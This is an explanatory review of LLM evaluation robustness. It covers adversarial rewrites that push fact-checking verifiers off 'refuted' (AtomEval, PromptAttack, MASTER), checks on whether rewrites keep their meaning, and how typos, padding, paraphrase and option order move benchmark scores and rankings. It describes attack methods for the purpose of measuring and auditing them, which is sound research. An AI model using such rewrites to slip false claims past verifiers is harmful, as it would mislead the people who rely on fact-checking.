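One of the 400 claims is "Danger UXB is a desk". According to the evidence, *Danger UXB* is a British television series about a bomb-disposal officer. GPT-4.1, told to remove or weaken details, wrote "Danger UXB is a television series." The verifier no longer answered "refuted", which counts as a success in the ordinary attack success rate. But the new claim is true, so the verifier was right to change its answer.

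### Three quarters of the successes fail the gate

The table gives the ordinary and the valid attack success rate for each combination.

| Instruction to the rewriter | Rewriter | Gemma verifier, all | Gemma verifier, valid | BERT verifier, all | BERT verifier, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use casual language or other vocabulary | GPT-4.1 | 17.07% | 2.40% | 12.69% | 10.27% |
| | Mistral-7B | 40.53% | 4.80% | 25.68% | 9.67% |
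| Make the claim more complex, with several statements, time references or ambiguous names | GPT-4.1 | 8.00% | 7.47% | 57.10% | 51.66% |
| | Mistral-7B | 68.27% | 8.80% | 90.03% | 15.11% |
| Mix in facts from other contexts | GPT-4.1 | 16.53% | 8.27% | 31.12% | 13.29% |
| | Mistral-7B | 37.07% | 4.27% | 58.61% | 14.20% |
| Remove or weaken details | GPT-4.1 | 41.07% | 2.13% | 25.08% | 1.51% |
| | Mistral-7B | 78.40% | 0.27% | 49.85% | 0.00% |
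| Keep the claim and add one unsupported detail | GPT-4.1 | 2.93% | 2.93% | 11.18% | 11.18% |
| | Mistral-7B | 41.87% | 6.67% | 38.97% | 12.69% |

Across all twenty combinations, 642 of the attacks' 2,644 apparent successes (24%) passed the gate. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B removed or weakened details and changed the Gemma verifier's answer on 294 of 375 claims, but only one of those rewrites still made the original claim. At the other extreme, GPT-4.1's complex rewrites succeeded against BERT on 57.10% of the claims, and nine in ten of these successes were valid.

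Invalid rewrites are more common among the successful rewrites than among all rewrites. The gate accepted only 24% of the successful ones, compared with 52.5% of a sample drawn evenly from all the combinations, whether or not the verifier changed its answer. A rewrite that changes the claim often changes the right answer too, so it is more likely to register as a success. This happened even without repeated attempts at each rewrite.

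Cen and colleagues also label how the rewrites go wrong. Their program found that about 60% of the invalid successes replaced part of the false claim with something the evidence supports, as with the television series. Many also dropped a detail or made it vaguer. These labels are less reliable than the gate. The program caught 62.5% of the replacements that human labelers found, and about a fifth of the replacements it reported were false alarms when checked against the human labels.

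The last two rows of the table compare two rewriters, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, given the same instruction to preserve the main claim and add one detail. All 48 of GPT-4.1's successful attacks passed the gate, compared with 67 of Mistral-7B's 286. PromptAttack also instructs the model to keep the meaning unchanged, and these results suggest that a weak model may often fail to follow such an instruction.

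Counting only valid successes also changes which attacks and verifiers look strong. With complex rewrites against BERT, Mistral-7B has a much higher ordinary success rate than GPT-4.1 (90% compared to 57%) but a much lower valid success rate (15% compared to 52%). The average ordinary success rates against the two verifiers are similar, at 35% for Gemma and 40% for BERT, but the average valid success rate is about three times as high against BERT (14.0%, compared to 4.8% for Gemma).

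A similarity threshold would not have revealed this. Cen and colleagues tried discarding successes whose sentence similarity to the original was below 0.65. When GPT-4.1 removed details to attack the Gemma verifier, this threshold left a success rate of 40.27%, compared with 2.13% under the gate. They acknowledge that the threshold is lenient, but raising it would tend to discard the faithful rewrites first. Against BERT, GPT-4.1's successes from removing details had an average similarity of 0.840, and 94% of them were invalid, while its successes from complex rewrites averaged 0.803, and 90% were valid.

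Filtering for fluency did little better, since current language models write fluently whether or not they keep the meaning. Cen and colleagues discarded successful rewrites with a perplexity above 100, but this lowered Mistral-7B's success rate with complex rewrites against BERT only from 90.03% to 89.43%.

### How reliable is the gate?

Two annotators judged 400 pairs of claims and rewrites, 40 from each combination of rewriter and instruction, and settled their disagreements afterwards. The gate's verdict matched theirs in 87.5% of cases. Rejecting everything would have matched in 55%. The published error rates imply these counts:

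| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the rewrite valid | 170 | 10 |
| People judge it invalid | 40 | 180 |

About a fifth of the rewrites that the gate accepts are therefore invalid by human judgement, and it wrongly rejects far fewer. So the valid attack success rates are more likely to be too high than too low, although this could vary by type of rewrite.

When Cen and colleagues tested a version that judged each pair directly, without splitting the claims into atoms, it accepted 110 of the 220 invalid rewrites, compared with 40 for the full method. Studies that only ask a model whether two texts mean the same may therefore accept many invalid rewrites.

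The extractor's own test is harder to interpret. The extractor's output was correct for 94% of texts, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 with a suitable prompt. But the researchers trained the extractor on texts they had annotated in their own format, and the test measured agreement with that format, so GPT-4.1 may have lost points for reasonable atoms that followed other conventions.

The paper displays two rewrites that count as valid successes, and both are debatable. In one, GPT-4.1 wrote that Danger UXB "shares its name with a well-known British television series" and refers to a type of desk. This seems to describe a second thing with the same name, and evidence about the series doesn't refute that. In the other, "insider reports have indicated" that *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. The film dates from 2007, but such reports could still exist. A careful verifier could reasonably decline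 to label either claim "refuted". The desk example comes from the complex rewrites, where the gate accepted most successes, so even those accepted successes may include changed claims.

Cen and colleagues also tried to repair invalid rewrites. They took 40 successful attacks that had failed the gate, 20 for each verifier, and gave GPT-4.1 the original claim and AtomEval's diagnosis. They asked it to restore the missing or altered content and otherwise change as little as possible. All 40 repaired versions passed the gate, but only nine still succeeded as attacks, seven against BERT and two against Gemma.

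This suggests that most of the original successes depended on the change of meaning. But with 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that still worked runs from about 12% to 38%. The repairs may also have removed wording that confused the verifier for other reasons. The editor was not trying to keep the attack effective, and a rewriter that tried to do so while preserving the question's meaning could succeed more often.

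### Measuring how well each kind of change preserves meaning

Before testing any model, a tester can also measure how well a type of change preserves meaning. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) is an open-source library from IBM Research with 68 changes in 11 families, including typos, extra spaces, look-alike letters and paraphrases by a language model. The library only changes texts and does not use a victim model's answers, so it performs no adversarial selection. Each change has a fixed name and definition, because different studies can otherwise use "typos" to mean quite different changes.

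Tran applied the changes to six short texts and had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether the original and altered versions meant the same in each of 313 pairs. The model judged the meaning to be the same in every pair for layout changes, padding such as extra line breaks, and equivalent forms such as straight and curly quotation marks. It did so in 74% of pairs for word-level changes, including typos and synonyms. The average was 67% for all the changes meant to preserve meaning and 15% for a group that alters the task, for example by inserting hidden instructions.

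A lenient judge could reach a high rate by approving edits that hardly change anything, so Tran also measures edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. A large distance with a verdict of "same" shows that the judge approved a substantial rewrite, but not that the judge was right to approve it.

The judge seems to make mistakes in both directions. It often rejected character changes, such as digits replacing letters, although Tran says readers still recover the same meaning. It also approved a rewrite that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". With six texts, the rate for any single change is based on a handful of verdicts. Tran describes the figures as a demonstration that the method works, not as a validated ranking.

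Tran has already tried some of the changes on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, altering the questions but not the options. In one example, the misspelling "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" made a model switch from wind, the right answer, to snow. In another, two extra spaces in "Which of these objects is opaque?" made a model choose stained glass windows over a brick wall. The right answers clearly haven't changed, so these are real errors. Tran picked the twelve printed examples because the models failed on them, so they don't show how common such errors are.

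The average effects were small. Over 1,172 questions, realistic typos lowered accuracy by 2.30 percentage points, repeated letters by 1.88, word confusions such as "off" for "of" by 0.85 and doubled spaces by 0.34. These averages understate how often answers changed. Word confusions changed around fifty answers on each model, but many went from wrong to right, which offset losses in the score.

### What an audit of a knowledge test would check

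AtomEval's percentages don't apply to MMLU or GPQA. A verifier judges a single claim against evidence it is given, whereas in a knowledge test the model usually gets no evidence and has to choose among several options. The most extreme results also come from an instruction to remove or weaken details, so some loss of detail is expected. Even among the other four kinds of rewrite, though, the gate accepted only 32% of the successful attacks.

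An auditor could adapt the method to the planet question by combining the question and its correct option into the statement "Mercury is the planet in the Solar System with the shortest year". The statement's atom contains Mercury, the relation to its year, and two details that matter, "shortest" and "in the Solar System". The auditor would then build a statement from the rewritten question in the same way and check whether the original statement follows from it. "Mercury is the planet with the shortest day" would fail this check.

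A one-way check of this kind is too weak for a multiple-choice item, however. It would accept "Which planet in the Solar System is the smallest and has the shortest year?", although the addition gives the model a second route to Mercury. It also looks only at the correct option, while a rewrite can make another option defensible. A full audit would need to answer these questions about each rewrite:

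- Is the option in the answer key still right?
- Are all the other options still wrong? "Completes its turn in the least time" fails here.
- Does the item still test the same fact? "Which planet in the Solar System is the smallest?" does not.
- Does the rewrite keep the information needed to answer, without adding a clue or a misleading hint?
- Is it still clear how the model should give its answer?

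Checkers should first answer the rewritten question without seeing the original answer key or the model's answer. Otherwise they may overlook a changed word because they know what the question is supposed to ask. Many MMLU questions would need checkers who have studied the subject, and GPQA would need specialists. Mixing in some unaltered questions would help measure how often the checkers make mistakes, which AdvGLUE's rejection rates do not show.

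The auditor should also draw a separate sample from the successful attacks. Romanou and colleagues checked their typos and other fixed changes as a group, which suits a study that keeps every rewrite but not an attack, which keeps only the rewrites that succeed. Even if 90% of all rewrites are faithful, the share among the successes could be much lower, as it was in AtomEval. An auditor needs that second share to correct a published success rate, and a random sample of 100 successes would estimate it to within about ten percentage points.

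## How far do scores move when only wording or layout changes?

Many studies of rewording fix their changes in advance instead of searching for ones that make a model fail. For the planet question, the usual changes look like this:

| Change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | "Whcih planet in the Solar System has the shortest yaer?" | The words meant and their order |
| Spacing | "Which planet in the So lar System" | Every letter |
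| Padding | Five quotation marks before and after the prompt | The whole item |
| Persona or emotional phrase | "You are an astronomer." | The whole item |
| Paraphrase | "takes the least time to orbit the Sun" | The fact asked for |
| Layout | "A." in place of "(A)" | Every word of the question and options |
| Option order | Mercury moves from B to D | The question and the text of each option |

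Only reordering the options requires a new answer key. All seven changes alter the token sequence the model receives, which Tran gives as the reason an edit people barely notice can still change the model's answer.

### Fifteen changes and six tests

Brittlebench is the broadest study of such changes. Romanou and colleagues published it in March 2026 and revised it in October. They applied fifteen changes, one at a time, to six multiple-choice tests and ran eight models on the altered versions. The tests were MMLU, GPQA, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems) and LogiQA (logic).

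The table gives the losses for four of these models in percentage points, averaged over the six tests. A minus sign means the score rose. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning before answering.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 43.5% |
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.54 | 9.32 |
| Stopwords such as "the" deleted | 4.56 | 8.34 | 5.05 | 6.15 |
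| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| Random runs of spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.47 | 9.42 |
| Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 | 0.17 | 2.45 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 | 0.51 | 6.28 |
| Padding: quotation marks | 1.87 | 0.77 | 4.64 | 21.61 |
| Padding: spaces | −1.46 | −0.83 | 5.41 | 3.56 |
| Padding: line breaks | −1.00 | 0.11 | 1.97 | 3.29 |
| Persona added | 0.96 | 4.01 | 0.35 | 14.78 |
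| Emotional phrase added | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.83 | 2.53 |
| Explanatory paraphrase added | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.32 | −1.81 |
| Paraphrase: other words | 0.08 | 4.83 | 0.45 | −2.73 |
| Paraphrase: other sentence structure | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.49 | −1.78 |
| Paraphrase: free | −0.07 | 4.55 | 0.23 | −3.23 |

The paper's main results give only the largest loss in each group of changes. Claude Opus 4.5 lost up to 6.49 points on the six word-level changes at the top of the table and up to 0.38 on paraphrase, while GPT-5 lost up to 9.32 and 5.66. The average losses over the six word-level changes were smaller, at 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. Over all fifteen changes, the averages were 1.5 and 4.1.

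The largest losses also come from different changes. Claude's 6.49 is for random runs of spaces and GPT-5's 9.32 is for typos, so the gap between them reflects the kind of change as well as the model. Typos lowered GPT-5's score more than twice as much as Claude's, but runs of spaces lowered Claude's score more than GPT-5's.

Every change except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, even the spaces around punctuation, which hardly affected Claude or Qwen3-32B. Similar losses from such different edits could have a common cause, such as an unusually good run on the original questions or a difference in how the altered runs were scored. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so their results can't rule this out. The loss also varied widely between tests, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's 5.66-point loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

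On MMLU, typos lowered Claude's score by about two points, roughly half its average drop across the six tests. On MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA together, the worst word-level change lowered Claude's score by 6.2 points and GPT-5's by 12.2.

### How many typos is "typos"?

Brittlebench's harsh default settings give each word a 50% chance of a typo, so about five of the ten words in the planet question would be misspelled: "Whcih planet in the Sloar System hsa the shrotest yaer?" They also allow several errors in one word. Few people type this badly, so the drop in scores from typos is better read as a stress test result than as what an ordinary user would experience. For merged and split words, the chance is 30% per word. The program that adds extra spaces inserts one to ten spaces after about a tenth of the characters.

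As Romanou and colleagues added more typos to prompts for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell almost steadily. Extra spaces and line breaks had a small and irregular effect, while larger numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops. Combining two changes could lower accuracy much more than either change alone. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to 45%, and the result depended on which change came first.

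*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports large losses from much lighter damage. With typos in only 5% of the words in MMLU questions, GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% and Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%. Raising the rate to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini only to 68.8%, so more than half of its loss had already occurred at 5%. This is strange if each typo does some harm, and it could mean that something else differed between the clean and altered runs. Both models are also well behind current ones.

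### Splitting the variance

An average loss doesn't tell us whether a model has trouble with the same questions every time or with different ones under each change. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then split the variance of these marks. Here is a made-up example with four questions in four versions:

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right (p) | p × (1 − p) |
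|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The last column is the variance within a question. It is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, and highest when the model is right half the time. The calculation goes as follows:

total variance = share of all answers that are right × share that are wrong = 9/16 × 7/16 = 0.246

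prompt sensitivity = average of the last column = 0.109

item difficulty = variance of p across the questions = 0.137

brittleness = prompt sensitivity ÷ total variance = 0.109 ÷ 0.246 = 44%

Prompt sensitivity and item difficulty always add up to the total variance. Questions 1 and 4 contribute only to item difficulty, because rewording never changes whether the model gets them right. All the prompt sensitivity comes from questions 2 and 3.

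By this measure, rewording accounts for about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. It accounts for over half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty accounts for the largest share on the other four tests.

Brittleness is prompt sensitivity divided by total variance. A brittleness of 50% doesn't mean that half the answers change or that the score could fall by half. Brittleness can also rise just because total variance shrinks. Suppose the model in the example starts answering question 4 correctly in every version. Prompt sensitivity stays at 0.109, but total variance falls to 0.152, so brittleness rises from 44% to 72% even though the model is more accurate and no more sensitive to rewording.

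Romanou and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for MMLU and GPQA, which is that many models are now about equally competent on these tests, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing could also contribute, especially for small models on GPQA. A model that picks a new letter at random for each version would have a brittleness of nearly 100%, because no question would be consistently easy or hard for it. Brittleness can therefore be high when a test is either too easy or too hard for the models.

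The fraction also depends on which changes are tested, since harsher typos would raise it. A change that turns a wrong answer right counts the same as one that turns a right answer wrong, and a switch between two wrong answers doesn't count.

### Did the questions survive?

Brittlebench requires each change to keep the right answer and the information needed to answer the question. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check the four changes most likely to break this rule: typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. They tested 100 altered questions for each combination of change and test, 2,400 in all. GPT-5 flagged five as having lost something crucial, so 99.8% passed.

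Three experts labelled a smaller sample, 35 questions per combination, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. The paper doesn't give the share of questions the experts flagged, but if GPT-5 flagged as few in that sample as in the larger one, the experts must have flagged about 6%. A failure rate of several percent would leave most questions intact, but it could explain part of a four-point loss.

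Deleting stopwords is the riskiest of the four changes, since common lists of stopwords include "not". Deleting "not" from "Which of these is not a planet?" reverses its meaning and makes the old answer key wrong. Tran's version of this change keeps negations and logical words. The description of Brittlebench doesn't list the words its program deletes, but it mentions failures caused by deleting "of" or "to" from a relation between quantities. At most five of the 600 questions with deleted stopwords failed GPT-5's check, so lost negations were probably rare, unless GPT-5 missed them.

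GPT-4o both wrote and graded the paraphrases, so it may have missed changes in meaning that it introduced itself. Three experts therefore rated a sample too, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. These ratings suggest that the paraphrases are generally good, but similarity ratings are weaker evidence than a check of the answer key, because raters can overlook a single changed word.

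Paraphrasing by a language model may also make questions easier. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o could be standardising the wording, or that models may do better on text written by models. Llama 3.1 8B's gains of up to 3.2 points are consistent with either explanation. A small loss under GPT-4o's paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the more varied ways people ask questions.

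Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. When Romanou and colleagues applied word-level changes to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied split words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs did not run. This problem does not arise with multiple-choice questions, because the model only has to pick an option.

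### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested changes of vocabulary and grammar separately. They gave 23 models the original MMLU and two versions rewritten by Llama 3.3 70B. For the lexical version, Llama replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a parser identified which of eight rearrangements a sentence allowed, such as changing an active clause to passive, and Llama applied one of them while keeping the same words.

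The synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and the rearrangements by 1.64. Some of the results were:

| Model | Original MMLU | Loss with synonyms | Loss with rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0% | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

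The losses from synonyms are far larger than those in Brittlebench, where paraphrasing with different words lowered Claude's score by 0.08 points and Qwen3-32B's by 0.45. The reason may be that the synonyms replace established terms, as in the example Kostić and colleagues print. The original question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the lexical version, the right option is "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong ones include "Anticipation-benefit" for "Expectancy-value".

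The prompt told Llama to keep specialist terms, but in this example it replaced "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "ladder of necessities". A psychology student could probably still work out the answer, but the item now also tests whether they can decode an unfamiliar name. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of their rewrites, so we can't tell how much of the 7.72 points comes from lost terminology. Brittlebench asked GPT-4o to paraphrase only the question.

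The pattern across models is also consistent with the rewriting having damaged some questions. All 18 models that started above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, regardless of developer. If the same questions had been spoiled for every model, strong models would lose similar amounts, and weak models would lose less because they had answered fewer of those questions correctly. Kostić and colleagues interpret the strong correlation between model size and loss on MMLU (0.84) as evidence that larger models are less robust on this test, but a model that starts near the 25% expected from guessing has little to lose. As a share of their original scores, GPT-OSS-120b lost 11% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 13%.

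The smaller loss from rearranged sentences is easier to interpret. In the printed example, the options keep their wording, and the question is reordered without changing its meaning. Most models lose about two points, which is probably close to the effect of changing only the grammar on an MMLU score.

Score differences are much larger when each question is tested in many phrasings. *The Wording Effect* (2026) compares worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every phrasing correctly, with best-case accuracy, which requires a correct answer to at least one phrasing. The gap averaged 74.7 points across 24 model-test pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wording, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

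Much of that gap comes from the number of phrasings. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each phrasing correctly, it would answer all twenty correctly on only 36% of questions.

### When do rankings change?

In Brittlebench, a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A change that lowered every score equally would do little harm, because people often use test scores to choose between models. Nobody chose the Brittlebench changes to favour a model, whereas Dubrovsky and colleagues used attacks to try to make one competitor do worse.

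The 63% counts any difference in the order, including two neighbours swapping places. Spearman's rank correlation shows how big the differences were:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, so the divisor is 210. If two models with adjacent ranks swap places, the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 210, or 0.94. If the top model drops to fourth and the three below it each move up one place, the correlation is 0.66.

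Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation between model rankings before and after the change was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. That is slightly more disruption than if two neighbouring models swapped places on each test. The average was 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, roughly equivalent to the top model dropping to fourth. Solved examples made the rankings more stable, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.97.

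Padding changes the ranking of models so much because it lowers some models' scores far more than others'. Averaged over the six tests, Qwen3-8B scored 78.5% on the original questions and Qwen3-4B scored 75.7%. With five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, Qwen3-8B fell to 62.0%, below Qwen3-4B at 68.5%. Rewording the questions can also reverse the order of models whose original scores are close. Llama 3.3 70B led Llama 3.1 70B by less than two points on the original questions but scored lower under all three kinds of paraphrase.

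On MMLU, by contrast, Kostić and colleagues found almost no change in the ranking of 23 models. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse, was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for rearranged sentences. A tau of 0.98 means that only two or three of the 253 pairs reversed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also reports that paraphrasing questions lowered scores but largely preserved rankings.

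These results are compatible with the 63%. Rewording tends to lower all scores by similar amounts, and models of very different ability stay in the same order. Padding and personas can affect one model more than the others. Rankings are also less stable on some tasks than on others. For SQuAD, in which models find answers in a Wikipedia passage, tau was 0.93 with synonyms and 0.87 with rearranged sentences.

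### Moving the options

The effect of option order and layout was already well known by 2024. According to Kostić and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy varied widely with capitalisation, spacing and the style of option labels, regardless of model size. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) and Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that performance depended on the order of the options. Zheng and colleagues also introduced a measure of imbalance, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the positions of the right answer, which is high for a model that does better when the answer is A.

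Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, compared this measure with a simpler one, the share of questions on which a model changes its answer. They took 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and rotated the options so that the right answer appeared once in each position. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it picks the same option text in every rotation.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions with a changed answer | Imbalance between positions |
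|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 points |

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows almost no bias toward any answer position, yet it changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions. It gets some questions wrong when the correct answer moves to A and others when it moves to D. These changes cancel out, so a tester who looked only at the overall score or the imbalance between positions would miss them.

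*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results on models from the second half of 2026. The researchers used 1,700 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level knowledge test, and LEXam, a collection of law exam questions with up to 32 options. They gave six general models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, every question in eight orders. All six ran at low reasoning effort.

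Each model's accuracy varied by only 1.1 to 2.6 points across the eight option orders, but many individual answers changed. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 10% of its answers: 56 went from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right, and 52 from one wrong option to another. Its score rose by about a third of a point.

Reordering caused only a small part of this. When GPT-6.1 Sol received the questions eight times in the *same* order, it changed its answer at least once on 18% of them. For the six general models, reordering raised the share of changed answers by 2 to 7 points compared with repetition alone. Hanna and Feng have no such comparison, so some of the changes in their table may also be random variation.

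Answers rarely changed on the 487 questions that all the models in the comparison first answered correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol was right in all eight orders of the answer options on 98.4% of these questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 97.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 96.1%. Reordering the options should therefore lower the best models' scores only slightly on a saturated test such as GPQA Diamond.

Option order matters much more for decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. For Jev, a commercial decision model, reordering the options raised the share of changed answers by 26 percentage points compared with repeating the same request. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested five other decision models that always gave the same answer to a repeated request. Shuffling the options changed 31% to 55% of their answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to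 ten options. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026), decision models kept 36% to 87% of their MMLU-Pro accuracy under the worst-case order.

These figures don't carry over to general chat models, but they show that a model can always give the same answer to an identical prompt and still depend heavily on the order of the options. Order also seems to matter more when the list is long. Jev changed its answer on about 21% of LEXam questions with four options and about 70% of those with 32, although the two groups contain different questions.

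### Does reasoning first help?

Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers raises accuracy but makes it only slightly more robust to small changes in the prompt. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts with typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces. Without reasoning, these changes lowered its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a loss of 2.79 points. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a loss of 2.38 points. The 0.41-point difference between these losses is statistically significant but tiny.

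Both losses are well below the average of 5.1 points for the same three changes in the main results. This analysis pools all the questions, so MMLU, the largest of the six tests, counts for more. It also leaves out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer, so unreadable answers may account for some of the 5.1-point loss.

Romanou and colleagues think that reasoning helps only if the altered prompt doesn't also spoil the reasoning. They had GPT-5 grade the reasoning from 0 to 100 without seeing the final answer. Grades fell by two to three points when the prompts were altered, and higher grades went with more correct answers. This correlation doesn't show that better reasoning caused the correct answers, since hard questions could produce both poor reasoning and wrong answers.

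Models trained to reason seem largely unaffected by personas and option order, at least on questions they usually answer correctly. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and a third asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. Shuffling the options made no meaningful difference either.

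In Brittlebench, a persona lowered GPT-5's score by 4.0 points, but the model ran with minimal reasoning. It used full reasoning in Ku's test, which may explain the different result. The test material may also explain it, because the admission test measures logic and reading more than knowledge, and a model that scores 98% has few uncertain answers that could become wrong.

Reasoning may help less against typos. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, replaced one letter with a neighbouring key in 10% of the words of four tests, covering reading, everyday physics, sentence completion and arithmetic. GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and 14.7 points with it set to high, but they used only 100 questions per test for this model, so the difference between the two losses could be chance. They attribute such losses to misspellings splitting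 familiar words into unusual tokens. Fillers such as "um", which add tokens but leave the words whole, had almost no effect on the four open models they tested.

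## What else can make accuracy fall when prompts are rewritten?

A score can fall for reasons other than the new wording, even if every rewrite leaves its question intact. Researchers may report the worst of many attempts, mistake a model's random errors for effects of the rewrite, or use a scoring program that misses right answers. Altered text can also push a model towards one option regardless of the question. A model may have memorised the published wording of a popular test, and one group of researchers explains losses on MMLU this way.

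### One success in nine attempts

PromptAttack's success rate of 48.34% against GPT-3.5 comes from nine attempts at each item. When Xu and colleagues tested the nine editing instructions separately, with the five examples in the attack prompt, each instruction succeeded on 6.76% to 16.99% of items, or 12.5% on average. With the same model and the same kinds of rewrite, the success rate therefore rises from about one in eight to nearly one in two when the attack uses nine attempts per item instead of one.

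If the nine instructions succeeded independently of one another, the combined rate would be:

1 − (0.8995 × 0.8342 × 0.8963 × 0.9324 × 0.9159 × 0.8664 × 0.8477 × 0.8504 × 0.8301) = 1 − 0.298 = 70%

Each number in the brackets is one instruction's failure rate. The actual rate is 22 points lower, and the same calculation gives a gap of 15 to 25 points on each of the six datasets.

The gap suggests that the successes cluster on certain items. The nine success rates add up to 1.13 successes per item. If all of these successes occurred on 48.34% of the items, an average of 2.3 instructions succeeded on each of those items, compared with 1.6 if the successes had been independent. A hypothetical case gives similar figures to the published ones. If each instruction had a 25% chance of succeeding on any item in one half of the set and never succeeded on the other half, the average success rate for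 one instruction would be 12.5%, and at least one of the nine would succeed on 46% of the items.

The figures don't show what makes an item vulnerable. The review might mix praise and criticism, so that any edit could change the verdict, or GPT-3.5 might have been unsure about the item before the edit. In either case, a tenth instruction would probably add fewer new successes than its own success rate suggests, because many of its successes would be on items where the attack had already succeeded.

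Attacks succeed much more often when they are allowed more attempts. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes MASTER, an attack in which one model rewrites a maths problem, a verifier checks the meaning and the answer, and the rewriter uses the verifier's comments for its next try. The attack stops at the first success. On school arithmetic problems that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, it succeeded 64% of the time with up to 15 rewrites per problem and 88% with up to 50. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate rose from 78% to 97%.

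### Average and worst-case accuracy

A study that uses a fixed list of rewrites can also lower reported accuracy without searching for failures, if it scores each question by its worst version. Suppose a model answers ten questions in three versions each and misses one question in each version, a different one each time. It scores 90% on every version, but it answers only seven questions correctly in all three, so its worst-case accuracy is 70%.

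Adding more versions of a prompt can raise or lower average accuracy, but it can only lower worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged. The same set of answers can therefore show a two-point drop in average accuracy and a twenty-point drop in worst-case accuracy. Brittlebench's largest-drop figures use the worst change for a whole test, so they would still give 90% in the example.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, recommend using a model's worst result across paraphrases of a prompt to measure the lower bound on its performance. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of a set of everyday requests to chat models, and people checked and corrected them. They score responses by win rate, not accuracy. A GPT-4 model estimates the probability that a response beats its own response to the same request, so 50% means the two are equally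 good.

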